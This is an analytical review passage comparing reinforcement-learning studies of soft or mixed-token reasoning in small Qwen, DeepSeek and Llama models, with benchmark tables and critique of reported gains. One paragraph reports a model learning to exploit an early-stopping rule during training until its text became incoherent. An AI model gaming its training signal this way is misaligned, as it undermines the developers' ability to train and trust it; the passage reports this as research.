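Reinforcement learning with mixtures has produced its largest gains on puzzles. In *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, Jain and Rappazzo (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems. They mostly mixed two tokens at each step. Their first method takes the most probable tokens and gives them random weights from a Dirichlet distribution. The second samples distinct tokens, weights them by probability, and reinforces all of them. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs, with ten traces per question in training.

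| Task | Ordinary | Random weights | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 43.6 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
| Family relationships | 43.2 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| Graph colouring | 25.2 | 36.1 | 23.2 |
| Syllogisms | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.2 |
| Number sequences | 61.0 | 38.9 | 50.7 |
| Self-reference | 30.4 | 24.5 | 16.2 |
| Average of all ten | 44.9 | 47.2 | 48.1 |

The 30-point gain on integration and the 22-point loss on number sequences are both much too large to be noise. Integration gained the most even though it needs exact steps, which counts against Jain and Rappazzo's suggestion that mixtures hurt on such tasks. Their suggestion resembles Zou and colleagues' argument about certainty.

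The gains also don't consistently depend on whether a task requires search. On graph colouring, which does, one method gained 11 points and the other lost 2. Jain and Rappazzo left out mazes, sudoku and shortest paths, which would have been better tests of parallel exploration, because models didn't learn them with either ordinary or mixed tokens under the fixed training settings.

They also report that mixtures can match ordinary training with half as many training traces, and this holds on most of the tasks where mixtures win. Over all ten tasks, however, the two methods averaged 43.5% and 42.9% with five traces per question, below the 44.9% that ordinary training reached with ten. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the gains were only 1 to 2%.

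### A lead that existed before training

*Multiplex Thinking* reports a clearer advantage in mathematics. The experiments used versions of Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. At each step, the program samples K = 3 tokens and averages their embeddings, with weights based on the model's probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same data and settings. The table shows averages across six benchmarks, each run 64 times.

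| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Words, untrained | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Words, reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 37.7 |
| Soft tokens with Gumbel noise, untrained | 31.0 | 40.3 |
| Three-token mixtures, untrained | not reported | 40.5 |
| Three-token mixtures, reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 41.6 |

The larger model already scored 4.7 points higher with mixtures than with words before training. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 2.0 points with words and 1.1 with mixtures, which narrowed the gap to 3.8 points.

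Untrained mixtures probably did so well here because every response was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for these models. According to *SofT-GRPO*, the 7-billion-parameter model writes about 13,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 when allowed up to 32,768. Reasoning in words, it solves 55.7% of the problems with that limit but only 15.7% with the shorter one, so most of its failures under the shorter limit were probably unfinished responses. With the longer limit, untrained soft tokens with Gumbel noise lost their advantage, scoring 73.4% over five benchmarks against 73.6% for words.

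A test in *Multiplex Thinking* suggests the same. Raising the limit for words from 4,096 to 5,120 tokens increased the untrained model's score from 35.8% to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% that mixtures achieved with the original limit. The paper fairly presents this as a 20% saving in length, but it also shows that 25% more tokens closed four fifths of the gap between words and mixtures.

The mixtures may have saved tokens by making the model less random. Suppose one token has a probability of 70% and another has 30%. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 picks the first token 70% of the time. When three draws are mixed and weighted by probability, the first token has the larger share unless all three draws miss it, so it leads 97% of the time. If the model mainly follows the leading token, as Wu and colleagues found, the mixture behaves much like sampling at a lower temperature. But this may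 not be the full explanation, because a version with equal weights, in which the first token would lead only 78% of the time, scored nearly as well after training. Comparing the mixtures with words sampled at several temperatures would help test this explanation.

The trained mixtures had a larger advantage at large k. On AIME 2025, pass@1024 reached about 55% with the larger model, compared with about 40% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the difference is four or five problems. The paper has no comparison with majority voting.

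The mixtures in its printed example look more like different wordings than different lines of reasoning. In a problem about cars at a junction, the three draws differ in wording, such as "approaching", "pulling" and "arriving".

During training, the experimenters at first stopped the reasoning early after a run of confident tokens, as Cold Stop does. The model learned to exploit this rule, and its text became incoherent. The experimenters then switched to stopping only when the end-of-thinking marker was the most probable token.

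### Soft tokens that are nearly words

*SofT-GRPO* applied Gumbel noise to the same two DeepSeek models and to Llama 3.2 3B, mixing at most five tokens. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, soft | Pass@32, untrained | Pass@32, ordinary | Pass@32, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 61.28 | 61.39 | 83.23 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
| Llama, 3B | 32.60 | 32.83 | 56.26 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
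| DeepSeek, 7B | 73.69 | 73.74 | 88.07 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

Soft and ordinary training give practically the same single-attempt accuracy. On pass@32, soft training leads by 2.2 points on average, and about three quarters of that lead is a gain over the untrained model. But much of the lead comes from small benchmarks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, four extra problems on AIME and AMC account for about 90% of the difference. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the lead over ordinary training was statistically significant for pass@16 on AIME 2024 and for pass@32 on AMC. These significance tests account for chance in sampling answers, but not for chance differences between training runs.

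The "soft" tokens in this method contain very little mixing because its Gumbel temperature is 0.1, compared with the 0.5 that Wu and colleagues chose for untrained models. When two tokens are equally probable, one receives at least 99.998% of the weight in half of all draws, and the other gets more than a tenth in only 11% of draws. Training worked with these inputs, which are almost words, but collapsed when the temperature was raised to 0.25. The paper attributes this to vectors too far from the embeddings the model has learned.

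One trace from the trained model contains a token that mixes "No" with "Yeah", a combination the untrained model never produced on GSM8K. The paper presents this as a sign that the model keeps opposite branches open. Confirming this would require showing that later steps use both branches.

*SofT-GRPO* also claims a clear advantage over Butt and colleagues' method, scoring 47.2% against 41.3% on MATH-500 with the same Llama model and training data. The 41.3% comes from a model reasoning in soft tokens, but Butt and colleagues' fuzzy-trained model scored 46.5% when reasoning greedily in words. Its pass@32 was 83.3%, compared with 83.4% for *SofT-GRPO*.

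### One trace against a vote

Of these five studies, only *SofT-GRPO* reports results on majority voting after reinforcement learning in continuous tokens. These results cover the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same five benchmarks.

| Model and reasoning | One trace | maj@16 | maj@32 | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, words | 58.1 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 10,033 |
| Ordinary training, words | 61.3 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 5,298 |
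| Untrained, soft tokens | 56.3 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 10,483 |
| Soft training, soft tokens | 61.4 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 6,517 |

A single soft (continuous) trace scored 61.4%, well below the 73.1% from a vote over 16 ordinary traces from the untrained model. With a vote over 32 traces each, the soft-trained model scored 75.5% and the untrained model 75.4%.

Soft training reaches that score with shorter traces. Thirty-two of them contain about as many tokens as 21 from the untrained model, and a vote over those 21 would probably score between 73 and 75%. Soft training would then lead by a point or two for the same number of tokens. Its lead over ordinary training is 4.6 points at 32 traces, but that difference comes from about seven competition problems, and the lead at 16 traces is 0.9 points.

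The effect on trace length differed between models. Ordinary training nearly doubled the length of Llama's traces, to 5,254 tokens, while soft training cut them to 712 with the same average accuracy. This was the largest reduction in any of the experiments. But on the two DeepSeek models, soft training produced traces 23% and 4% longer than ordinary training did. Because each token involved so little mixing, extra capacity is unlikely to explain Llama's short traces.

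Training with soft tokens took two to three times as long as ordinary GRPO, mainly because generating the traces was slower, so ordinary GRPO could have run for two to three times as many steps in the same computing time.
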